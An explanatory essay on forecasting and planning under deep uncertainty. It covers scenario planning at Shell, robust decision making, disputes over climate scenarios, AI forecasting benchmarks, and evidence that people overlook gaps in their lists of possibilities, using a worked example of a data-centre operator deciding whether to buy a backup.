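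### How Shell wrote its scenarios

Scenario planning, the best-known way of planning without probabilities, comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that the system got a lot wrong even within those six years. Also in 1965, Shell told Ted Newland, who worked at its London headquarters, to think about the future. He later developed scenario planning with Pierre Wack, who had headed planning at Shell's French company.

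In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes a French company's failed early attempt at scenario planning. The company faced two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Combining them gave four scenarios, but these led only to simplistic and conflicting advice. Wack decided that planners first had to understand the forces behind the uncertainties.

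His team therefore studied what each major player in the oil market wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, which would give its government a reason to stop expanding production and try to raise prices. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more from it than it could usefully spend. The team found no country that had ample reserves and could use all the income from them, but Shell's official outlook assumed production would keep rising.

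The next step was to separate what was already fixed from what was still uncertain. Wack compared the fixed part to flooding on the Ganges. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper river, anyone can predict floods downstream within days. By 1973, his team thought a steep rise in oil prices was fixed in this sense, but they didn't know when it would come, how large it would be or how governments would react.

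In September 1972, Wack's team showed Shell's top managers six contrasting scenarios in two families. In the first family, an oil shortage began in about 1975, and the scenarios differed in how people responded. In the second, there was enough oil. One scenario in this second family required what the team called three miracles. Companies would have to find huge reserves in every promising region at once, producing countries would have to sell as much as their customers wanted, and there could be no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Wack included it to show managers how much their usual assumptions depended on luck.

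Finally, managers tested their plans in each future. Shell asked its larger operating companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the shortage scenarios, with one of the optimistic ones as a check. In 1973, the team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for it too early.

The oil embargo began that October. Shell (2013) says the scenarios had mentally prepared its decision-makers for the worst. Wack wrote, more modestly, that Shell was ready for the event but not for its timing, and that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of its critical decision centres were acting on what they had learned. Wilkinson and Kupers, one of whom had worked on Shell's scenario team, report that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company nearly ended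 the programme at least three times. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that the practice became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of its whole planning system.

The 1973 oil crisis is good evidence that scenarios can make people consider something they would otherwise have dismissed, but weaker evidence that scenarios improve decisions. Most accounts come from Shell or its former staff, and nobody knows how the company would have done with a good forecast instead.

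### Plausible but not probable

A colleague remembered Wack calling the analysis of probabilities "an enemy to thinking". In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Millett (2009) collects the reasons that Wack and his successors gave. A number makes a story look like a prediction, and an unlikely scenario may deserve more attention than a likely one if it is more dangerous. Teams can also usually agree on which scenarios are plausible, but rarely on how probable they are.

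Even so, Shell's planners made judgments of likelihood. Wack calls the shortage family "the most likely outcome". His case against the three miracles included an estimate from Shell's exploration staff that each region had a 30% chance of yielding the reserves it would need. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, all three would succeed 2.7% of the time. The team also dropped scenarios once they seemed implausible, which presumably meant too unlikely to plan for. So although the planners avoided ranking the scenarios they kept, they needed some idea of likelihood to choose them.

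Readers ranked scenarios even without probabilities. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess, and in 1989 two became the norm. Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, found that teams and executives came to favour the scenarios they found most interesting, which typically reflected wishful thinking and the company's biases. He thinks probabilities help because people have to explain them, which exposes their assumptions. Millett helped to develop software for producing such probabilities, so he is not neutral, but Shell's experience supports his complaint that people favour some scenarios for poor reasons.

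Scenarios help planners prepare only for the off-model events someone has thought of, so writing one about a solar storm doesn't answer the operator's question about everything else.

The AI can partly avoid this by describing effects instead of causes. "The centre is offline for three days and nobody knows why" covers many causes that no one has imagined. The operator can use this scenario to check whether customers' data is stored elsewhere, who would tell the customers, and how long the spare machines would last. These checks may reveal cheap improvements, but they won't settle whether a general backup is worth 2 units.

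### Finding where a plan fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making*, which uses a computer to examine hundreds or thousands of futures instead of a handful. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, which *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) defines as a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to put into a model of it, or how to value the results.

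Robust decision making starts with a plan, whereas the usual approach settles the probabilities first and then chooses the plan with the best expected result. Analysts run the plan through a model under many combinations of assumptions, note where it does badly, and look for the few conditions that the bad cases share. Only then do they ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, or whether changing the plan would remove the weakness.

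Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a Southern California water agency whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. They tested the plan in 200 cases. In 120 of them, its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. Costs ran this high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, the share of it reaching underground supplies fell by 3% or more, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Checking supply and demand every five years, and adjusting the plan when the gap grew too large, cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30. The agency chose a version with a few extra investments, which cut the number to 25.

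The plan failed in 60% of the cases, but that doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the cases to cover a wide range of assumptions. The method is supposed to prevent people from mistaking such a figure for a forecast.

The same RAND brief describes a dispute over a law under which the US government helps insurers cover losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress wanted to know whether renewing the law would cost taxpayers money. The analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Two government bodies had concluded that the law would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay for none of the uninsured losses. At almost any other level of compensation, the law saved money.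 The analysts started from a risk company's estimates of the probability of attacks, but they found that the answer depended more on the assumption about Congress than on getting those estimates exactly right.

The operator can run the same kind of analysis on the outage. The backup is worth buying if the probability of an unlisted outage, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is more than 2 units. The probability must therefore exceed 4% if the loss is 50 units, 2% if it is 100, and 0.4% if it is 500. The AI's estimates ran from 0.5% to 5%. If the operator finds that an outage would cost 500 units, the backup is worth buying at every one of those estimates, and the AI no longer has to choose between its methods.

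The search may also suggest a plan that nobody had considered. Suppose that for 0.5 units the operator could install a connection point for hired equipment, which would reduce the loss from an unlisted outage from 100 units to 40. The average cost of each plan, including its price, would be:

| Probability of an unlisted outage | Do nothing | Connection point | Full backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
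| 2% | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |

An operator's *regret* is how much more the chosen plan costs than the best one. For probabilities between 0.5% and 5%, regret can reach 3 units for doing nothing and 1.5 for the full backup, but only 0.5 for the connection point. The connection point is therefore a robust choice, even though it isn't the cheapest plan at either end of the range.

But this result depends on which probabilities the operator includes. If they ranged from 0 to 100%, regret could reach 38.5 units for the connection point and only 2 for the full backup, so the backup would look more robust. To get a sensible answer, the operator has to exclude the extreme cases because they are too unlikely. The operator therefore still judges likelihood when choosing cases, much as Shell's planners did when they dropped implausible scenarios.

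Lempert and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because people have to decide explicitly which futures they will remain vulnerable to. They advise reviewers to ask what plausible models and assumptions the analysts have neglected. That is good advice, but a computer can't follow it unaided. All 200 of the water agency's cases came from one model with six uncertain quantities, so a threat that the model didn't represent could not appear in any of them.

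### The dispute over climate scenarios

The largest test of scenarios without probabilities has been in climate science. Future warming depends partly on how much greenhouse gas people emit, and in 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of emissions up to 2100. Six modelling teams developed them from four storylines about population, technology and the economy. The IPCC described all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". *2.2 Scenarios*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, explains that nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to the assumptions behind such scenarios or to major shifts in society.

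The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected almost at once, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. The 2001 assessment had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100, and a government that thought the top of that range was a remote possibility would prepare differently from one that thought it was an even chance. Schneider worried most that if experts didn't provide probabilities, readers would invent worse ones.

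Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, while the social and economic history of the twenty-first century will happen only once. A Bayesian would answer that a credence doesn't require repetition. That explains how such a probability can be meaningful, but doesn't show that it would be accurate.

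Schneider was soon proved right about readers when, in the same year, climate modellers who needed probabilities of warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely because the IPCC had given them no other weights. Scenarios can be equally valid without being equally likely, and the probabilities that equal weights produce depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC sorted them into four storylines and six groups, and three of the groups belonged to a single storyline of rapid growth. That storyline would get a probability of one half if the six groups were equally likely, but one quarter if the four storylines were. The AI had the same problem when equal shares gave the unlisted outage a probability of either 50% or 20%.

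In 2004, Nakicenovic joined Lempert in proposing robust decision making. They accepted probabilities for physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but found them less convincing for future emissions. They also warned that decision-makers tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their existing values. If so, publishing official probabilities would not stop readers from choosing their own.

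In its next assessment, the IPCC (2007) presented both positions without settling the matter and still defined scenarios as plausible descriptions "without ascribed likelihoods".

The argument returned over RCP8.5, the highest scenario in a set published in 2011. Many studies presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that this was misleading, since the scenario assumed a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They wanted scientists to label it an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed that year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had matched the scenario to within 1% and that it remained useful for planning up to 2050.

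Both sides could be right about the figures, because a scenario can match emissions for fifteen years and still be a poor guide to the end of the century. In 2021, the IPCC again generally declined to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, but it noted that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 now looked unlikely because of changes in the energy sector. The designers of the scenarios for the next round of climate models went further, judging emissions that high implausible and lowering the top of their range.

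This history supports Schneider's view of how people use scenarios. For years, many readers treated an extreme case as the expected one, and a plain statement that it was unlikely would have helped. The history doesn't show that experts in 2000 or 2011 could have given accurate probabilities, since they would have had to foresee the fall in the price of solar power. They could have ranked the scenarios roughly without claiming to know more. Lempert (2025) still maintains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and even dangerous, for problems like climate change.

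### Unknown effects on the far future

Anthony DiGiovanni has applied a similar argument to ethics in a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. He addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. To compare two actions, they have to consider all the consequences of each. But many of these consequences have not occurred to anyone, and people understand others only vaguely. DiGiovanni concludes that altruists' estimates of an action's total value should be so imprecise that they give no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

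He argues against the claim that a particular action makes the whole future better on balance. He accepts that people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, and that ordinary judgment can work when someone considers only the effects on their own family or neighbours.

One reply is that an altruist can still choose when the estimated totals range from bad to good. Suppose an action looks beneficial under one set of starting assumptions and harmful under another. Someone who finds the first set more plausible overall could act on it without giving either set an exact weight. This reasonably describes how people decide, but DiGiovanni can ask why their sense of plausibility should be reliable about consequences they have never considered.

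Another reply is to assume that the unknown effects of most actions are small. Speculative arguments about the far future would then need strong evidence, and well-measured benefits, such as the lives that malaria nets save, would usually determine the choice. Statisticians do something similar when they limit how closely a model fits noisy data. But they can check the result against new data, whereas nobody will ever observe the total effect of a donation on the next million years. The assumption may be a sensible policy, but it isn't evidence that the unknown effects are small.

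Altruists could also spend more on finding out what they have missed. This will help with some questions but won't avoid the problem entirely, because research also has unknown effects on the far future.

The operator is in a much better position because only the next year matters for the backup, the loss has a known size, and records from other centres show how often surprises have happened. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest where none of these conditions holds, so it gives little support to an AI that refuses to estimate the probability of the outage.

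### Extinction probabilities and policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to arrive at a probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does, but there are none, and no other set of events is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which they regard as a feeling turned into a number.

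Proponents of scenarios without probabilities don't think a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is enough reason to trust their estimate for a rare and unfamiliar event, because the skill may not carry over. They would rather have governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is close to robust decision making, and it works well for measures such as better protection against cyberattacks, which are worth having anyway.

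Using scenarios without probabilities works less well for expensive measures. A long halt to AI development would be a serious mistake if the risk were one in a million, and might be an obvious choice if it were one in five. Ruling out a halt because the estimates are unreliable is therefore not neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that this is no reason to treat an invented 10% as a measurement. But a government can ask instead how high the risk would have to be to justify a halt, and publish that threshold with the reasons for thinking the risk is above or below it. Critics could then dispute the reasons without first agreeing on a probability.

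Some scenario writers, unlike Wack, do give probabilities. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, tells a detailed story of rapid AI progress with two possible endings. They presented it as their best guess, not just a plausible future, and separately published probabilities for when important capabilities would arrive, so readers can see how likely they thought some of the main steps were. But those probabilities don't apply to the story as a whole. Each added detail makes the full story less likely to come true, even though it may make the story more convincing to readers.

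### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Planners have long tried to combine scenarios with probabilities. According to Millett, General Electric assigned intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios of the American consumer market at about the time Shell was refusing to do so. Battelle, a research organisation, later built a more elaborate system. Its teams listed up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes by a target year, and assigned every outcome a starting probability. Experts then judged how each outcome would affect the others. A computer used their judgments to adjust the probabilities and find consistent combinations of outcomes, which became the scenarios.

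This method makes people state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague, and it can show which changes would make a desirable scenario more likely. But the computer can only combine outcomes that someone has entered, so its probabilities add up to 1 over an incomplete list, just as the AI's did.

Peter Scoblic, who studies how organisations plan for the future, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed a looser combination of scenarios and forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write scenarios without giving them probabilities, then add short-term questions whose answers would indicate which scenario the world is moving towards. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and anyone can score those probabilities once the answers are known.

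For the data centre, one scenario might concern the new type of battery and another the fire-suppression gas. The AI could forecast whether the battery's maker will announce a recall within six months, and whether another centre will report disks damaged by the gas. It might give the recall a probability of 10%. If a recall would be four times as likely with a serious hidden fault in the batteries as without one, a recall would multiply the odds of such a fault by four. The operator would learn something about the scenario well before an outage, and the AI would build up a record on related questions.

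That record wouldn't directly test the AI's judgment about unlisted outages, since every question comes from a scenario someone has written. But if several answers are very improbable under every scenario, the operator has a reason to look for a cause that none of the scenarios include.

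## How well do numerical forecasts work on unprecedented events?

Defenders of numerical forecasts and of scenarios mostly agree about coin tosses and next month's election, but they disagree about whether a probability for something that has never happened contains any information. If it doesn't, the operator might as well ignore the AI's 1.8% for an unlisted outage.

### Rounding off good forecasts

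John Stuart Mill thought probability judgments were "of no real value" unless they came from large amounts of reliable data. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested a version of this claim on forecasts about world politics, where such data are scarce. If the fine detail in a forecast is meaningless, rounding the forecast should not make it less accurate. Rounding might even improve accuracy by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

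They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands and replaced each forecast with the middle of its band. With two bands, every forecast below 50% became 25%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures mean that rounding reduced accuracy more.

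| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained groups | 49% | 18% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% | 6% |

Superforecasters scored in the top 2% in a year of the tournament. Rounding raised their Brier scores by large percentages partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to 25% raises the Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.0625. But the superforecasters' median increase was still 142% with two bands and 55% with three.

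The official bands, which the US Director of National Intelligence recommends to analysts, did little damage on average. But they would be useless to the data-centre operator, because the lowest band includes both 1% and 4%, and the operator should buy the backup at 4% but not at 1%.

These results count heavily against Mill. Each question concerned a one-off political event, but the volunteers' exact figures contained information that the bands lost. An event can also be unprecedented without being off-model. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention Greece leaving the eurozone as an event to which people can assign a probability. No country has left, but anyone can describe how it might happen and follow the news about it.

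The tournament is weaker evidence about the distant future, since the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters at predicting one-off events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports how AI systems did on questions generated automatically from data series, such as share prices, and on questions from prediction platforms, where people often ask about one-off events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (one-sided p = 0.41) and ranked above their median forecast on the platform questions.

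The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. It also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its point about prices matters here because an AI that copies a market relies on the traders' judgment, and there is no market to copy for unlisted outages at one data centre.

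The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval tournaments, in which professionals and AI bots forecast the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

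De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the main advantage of AI forecasters is speed, which lets them ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates where a human would have to take shortcuts. This advantage should shrink when there is no history to look up.

AI forecasting skill varies a good deal even among ordinary questions. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models, including GPT-5, on six subjects with 25 questions each. Without any news, the models answered 84 to 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but only 40 to 56% of the financial ones. Those models are now old and the samples were small. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters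 significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. A conditional question might ask how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

### Questions that someone could write in advance

Tournament organisers can only ask about events that someone has already described, so they cannot write a question about a particular cause of outages that nobody has thought of. The organisers of the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied also required every question to be precise enough for people to judge the outcome afterwards. Good Judgment quotes two examples of platform questions from ForecastBench: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

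The results are still relevant to off-model events, because an unforeseen cause can decide an ordinary question. Suppose forecasters predict whether a minister will still be in office in June, and she resigns over a kind of scandal nobody had imagined. Forecasters who allow only for the threats they can list will be too confident on questions like this and will score worse over time. Those who are well calibrated on such questions are probably leaving about the right amount of room for surprises, at least over a few months. The operator's question about any unlisted cause is of the same kind.

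But it takes many questions to check whether a forecaster leaves enough probability for surprises. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored its bots on 297. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1.5% probability to a surprise on each of 300 independent questions, when 2.5% would be right. On average there will be 7.5 surprises instead of the expected 4.5, but about 13% of the time there will be four or fewer, and nobody will notice the mistake. The error would barely affect a tournament score, but it would lead the operator to go without a backup worth buying.

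### When growth stops

Good average scores can hide poor performance when conditions change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under such changes among the things the field still needs.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a type of question on which more capable language models forecast worse. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines many benchmark results. Newer models have since overtaken these. For each future quantity, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, where the 10th percentile is the value it was supposed to think the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below.

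They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. It would be +1 if the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 if it always forecast worse.

Their first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival empires. The researchers stopped games between AI players partway through and gave the language models a written report on each one. The models then forecast each empire's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at several later points. The games were new, so no model could have read about the results. Across 28 models, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest.

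The reversal came from quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and their correlation at the longest horizon was −0.46. The correlation was also negative for territory, population and cities, though none of these results was significant alone. It was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which cannot fall in this game.

To find out what caused the reversal, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics. In each, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission between day 70 and day 149, and then infections declined. The models received only the first 60 days, as a list of unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

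The researchers then tried series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. This time the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. (An appendix to the paper describes this control as showing no correlation, but the models' ranking did not reverse on either account.) A crash therefore causes the problem only when the growth before it is faster than linear.

If infections double every ten days, another 210 days of the same growth multiplies them by about two million. A series that starts at zero and grows in a straight line reaches only 4.5 times its day-60 level over the same period. A model that correctly detects exponential growth and extrapolates it can therefore make a much larger error than one that misses the pattern.

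Merrill and colleagues found that the more capable models raised their 90% values to follow the growth but left their 10% values roughly unchanged. Their high forecasts were therefore much higher than those of weaker models, while they allowed for a crash about as much. In a separate experiment with versions of Llama 3.1, both greater size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased the errors. In the larger version, that training made the error at least ten times as large for 63% of the epidemics.

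### Measles and other real data

Researchers can produce almost any result by picking only series that are about to crash. Three of the study's real data sets have this weakness: COVID-19 in 60 countries (correlation −0.54), American house prices after 2005 (−0.67), and 12 episodes of hyperinflation (−0.59).

The measles data are better evidence because the researchers didn't select severe outbreaks. They used 1,339 seasonal records from American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, and gave the models case counts for the first 12 weeks of each season. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, −0.42 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. It did not reverse in the influenza data, which the researchers attribute to influenza's milder peaks.

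Warning the models that "the current trend may or may not continue" didn't help with COVID-19, where the correlation was −0.60 after the warning, and made little difference to hyperinflation, at −0.50. It helped with house prices, where the correlation rose to −0.26.

Telling the models what the data represented had mixed effects. For measles, one sentence identifying the series as data on a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison. Naming the country and start date for COVID-19 moved it from −0.49 to +0.39. The models' training data probably covered what happened in the pandemic, so memory may explain part of that improvement. For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks.

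In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Claude had described this possible break in the trend, so the break was not off-model, but Claude made almost no use of it in the forecast. Similarly, an AI told that its list of outage causes may be incomplete could acknowledge this in words without changing its numbers.

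### What a yes-or-no score misses

The outcome should fall below a model's 90% value 90% of the time. Across all the models, it did so only 61% of the time for the quantities in the game that can collapse, and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but their average error was larger because their high values, which suited the severe seasons, were far above the outcome in ordinary seasons.

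Whether this makes them worse forecasters depends on the score. Merrill and colleagues used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If F(z) is the probability a forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, and the outcome is y, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no question about whether the quantity will exceed some level. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

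Suppose two models forecast an outbreak, and both give a 25% chance of more than 500 cases. If there are 200 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.0625. But the first model's 90th percentile was 800 cases, and the second's was 80,000. A standard way of scoring a 90th percentile gives a penalty of one tenth of the gap if the forecast was too high and nine tenths if it was too low, so the first model's penalty is 60 and the second's is 7,980. If there had been 90,000 cases, the penalties would have been 80,280 and 9,000. The higher forecast can be reasonable, but it will usually score worse where most outbreaks stop growing early.

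In the game, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions, compared with −0.42 for quantities at the longest horizon. The researchers then turned the models' own forecasts of the four quantities that can collapse into yes-or-no forecasts. For the same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under CRPS. For measles, they tried nine cut-offs, and the more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. The cut-offs all lay within the range of cases that occurred, while much of the penalty came from forecasts far above that range.

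ForecastBench and similar tests have used yes-or-no questions, so they would not reveal this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which employs Merrill and his co-authors, planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026.

In the example, an unlisted outage always causes a loss of 100 units, so the operator's decision about backup depends only on whether an outage is likely enough, not on how long it would last. The more capable model may well be the better choice here. If the loss grew with the length of the outage, the operator would also need a forecast of that length, and a far too high upper value could make an overpriced backup seem worth buying.

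### The record on AI progress

Forecasters have had particular trouble with AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. He gives the example that in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. That November, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

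A 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025 if the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1. But someone who gives 5% to each of 20 events should expect about one of them to happen. If the events are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, so a critic who looks for a bad miss afterwards will usually find one.

A single miss can still be informative. Suppose we don't know whether events about AI that forecasters put at 5% really happen 5% of the time or 25% of the time. The proof was five times as likely in the second case, so it multiplies the odds of that case by five. Someone who gave the second case a 50% chance should raise that to 83%, and someone who gave it 10% should raise that to 36%. These figures assume that nobody picked this forecast because it had failed.

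Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than a single miss, but weaker than the same number of independent misses would be. If AI is improving faster than forecasters assume, their forecasts about mathematics, programming and science will all be too low, so ten misses may reflect one mistake. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

The miss shows how a reasonable base rate can fail, though it isn't strictly evidence about off-model events, since the forecasters considered the event and gave it a probability. From 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven problems, to the end of 2025, mathematicians solved one. That rate, about 4% a year, is close to the forecasters' figure, but it comes from a period when AI could not do research mathematics. The count of one-off outages has the same weakness.

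*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives another reason for the difficulty. Forecasting works best with clear definitions, which are hard to write for vague ideas such as human-level AI. Several overlapping questions can capture such an idea better than one, but they take more work and are dull to answer. This explanation does not apply to the Millennium Problems, which have precise mathematical statements.

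### How often error bars fail

A forecaster who can't foresee a particular flaw in a model can still find out how often similar models have had flaws. Physics has good records for this, because physicists publish measurements with error bars that allow for the sources of error they know about, and later measurements are often much more precise. If the later value is far outside the old error bar, the earlier physicists probably missed a source of error.

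Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this comparison in 1986. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the better values fell outside ranges that should have missed 2% of them. In seven other groups of 14 to 40 estimates each, 7% to 57% fell outside, with a median of 14%. People outside physics tend to do worse. When psychologists ask experts and lay people for ranges that should miss 2% of true values, the ranges typically miss 20% to 45%.

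Shlyakhter (1994) found similar overconfidence in projections of national populations and American energy use. He proposed using the record of past errors to correct new risk estimates, with an exponential curve in place of the usual normal distribution for large errors. If u describes how slowly the curve falls, then

P(error greater than x standard deviations) = e^(−x/u).

The range in Henrion and Fischhoff's comparison extends about 2.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The curve gives their median of 14% outside that range when u is about 1.17. The chance of an error greater than five standard deviations is then about 1 in 70, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million under the normal distribution. Using the 7% from the particle data instead gives about 1 in 300. Particle physicists now usually require a result of five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, because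 so many weaker results turned out to be wrong.

Such records provide measured rates of flaws, which can be used as an input to Ord and colleagues' formula. But the rates differ widely between fields, and someone still has to decide which record applies to a new model. An AI that has kept its own past ranges can use those if the next case resembles the earlier ones.

A failure rate also doesn't show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. Leaving out a cause of outages has a more predictable effect. If the AI is right about the causes it lists, any cause it left out can only make an outage more likely.

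## Can a forecaster tell that its list of possibilities is incomplete?

An AI can allow for gaps in its list of possibilities by reserving probability for unlisted ones, widening its range or declining to answer. To avoid being equally cautious about every question, it needs some way to tell when a gap is serious. It could inspect the list or check how well the listed hypotheses predict what happens.

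### A car that won't start

People are bad at telling whether a list is complete by looking at it. The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 experiment with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch would cause.

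Two other groups saw the tree with three of its six main branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
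| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if nothing were forgotten | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

After the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, "all other problems" should have gained 39 percentage points. It gained about 6, and the rest went to the remaining branches. The students did this even though the instructions warned that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

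A second experiment gave the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. That would be a worse mistake for the data-centre operator, because a short list could lower the estimate of the total risk as well as divide it wrongly.

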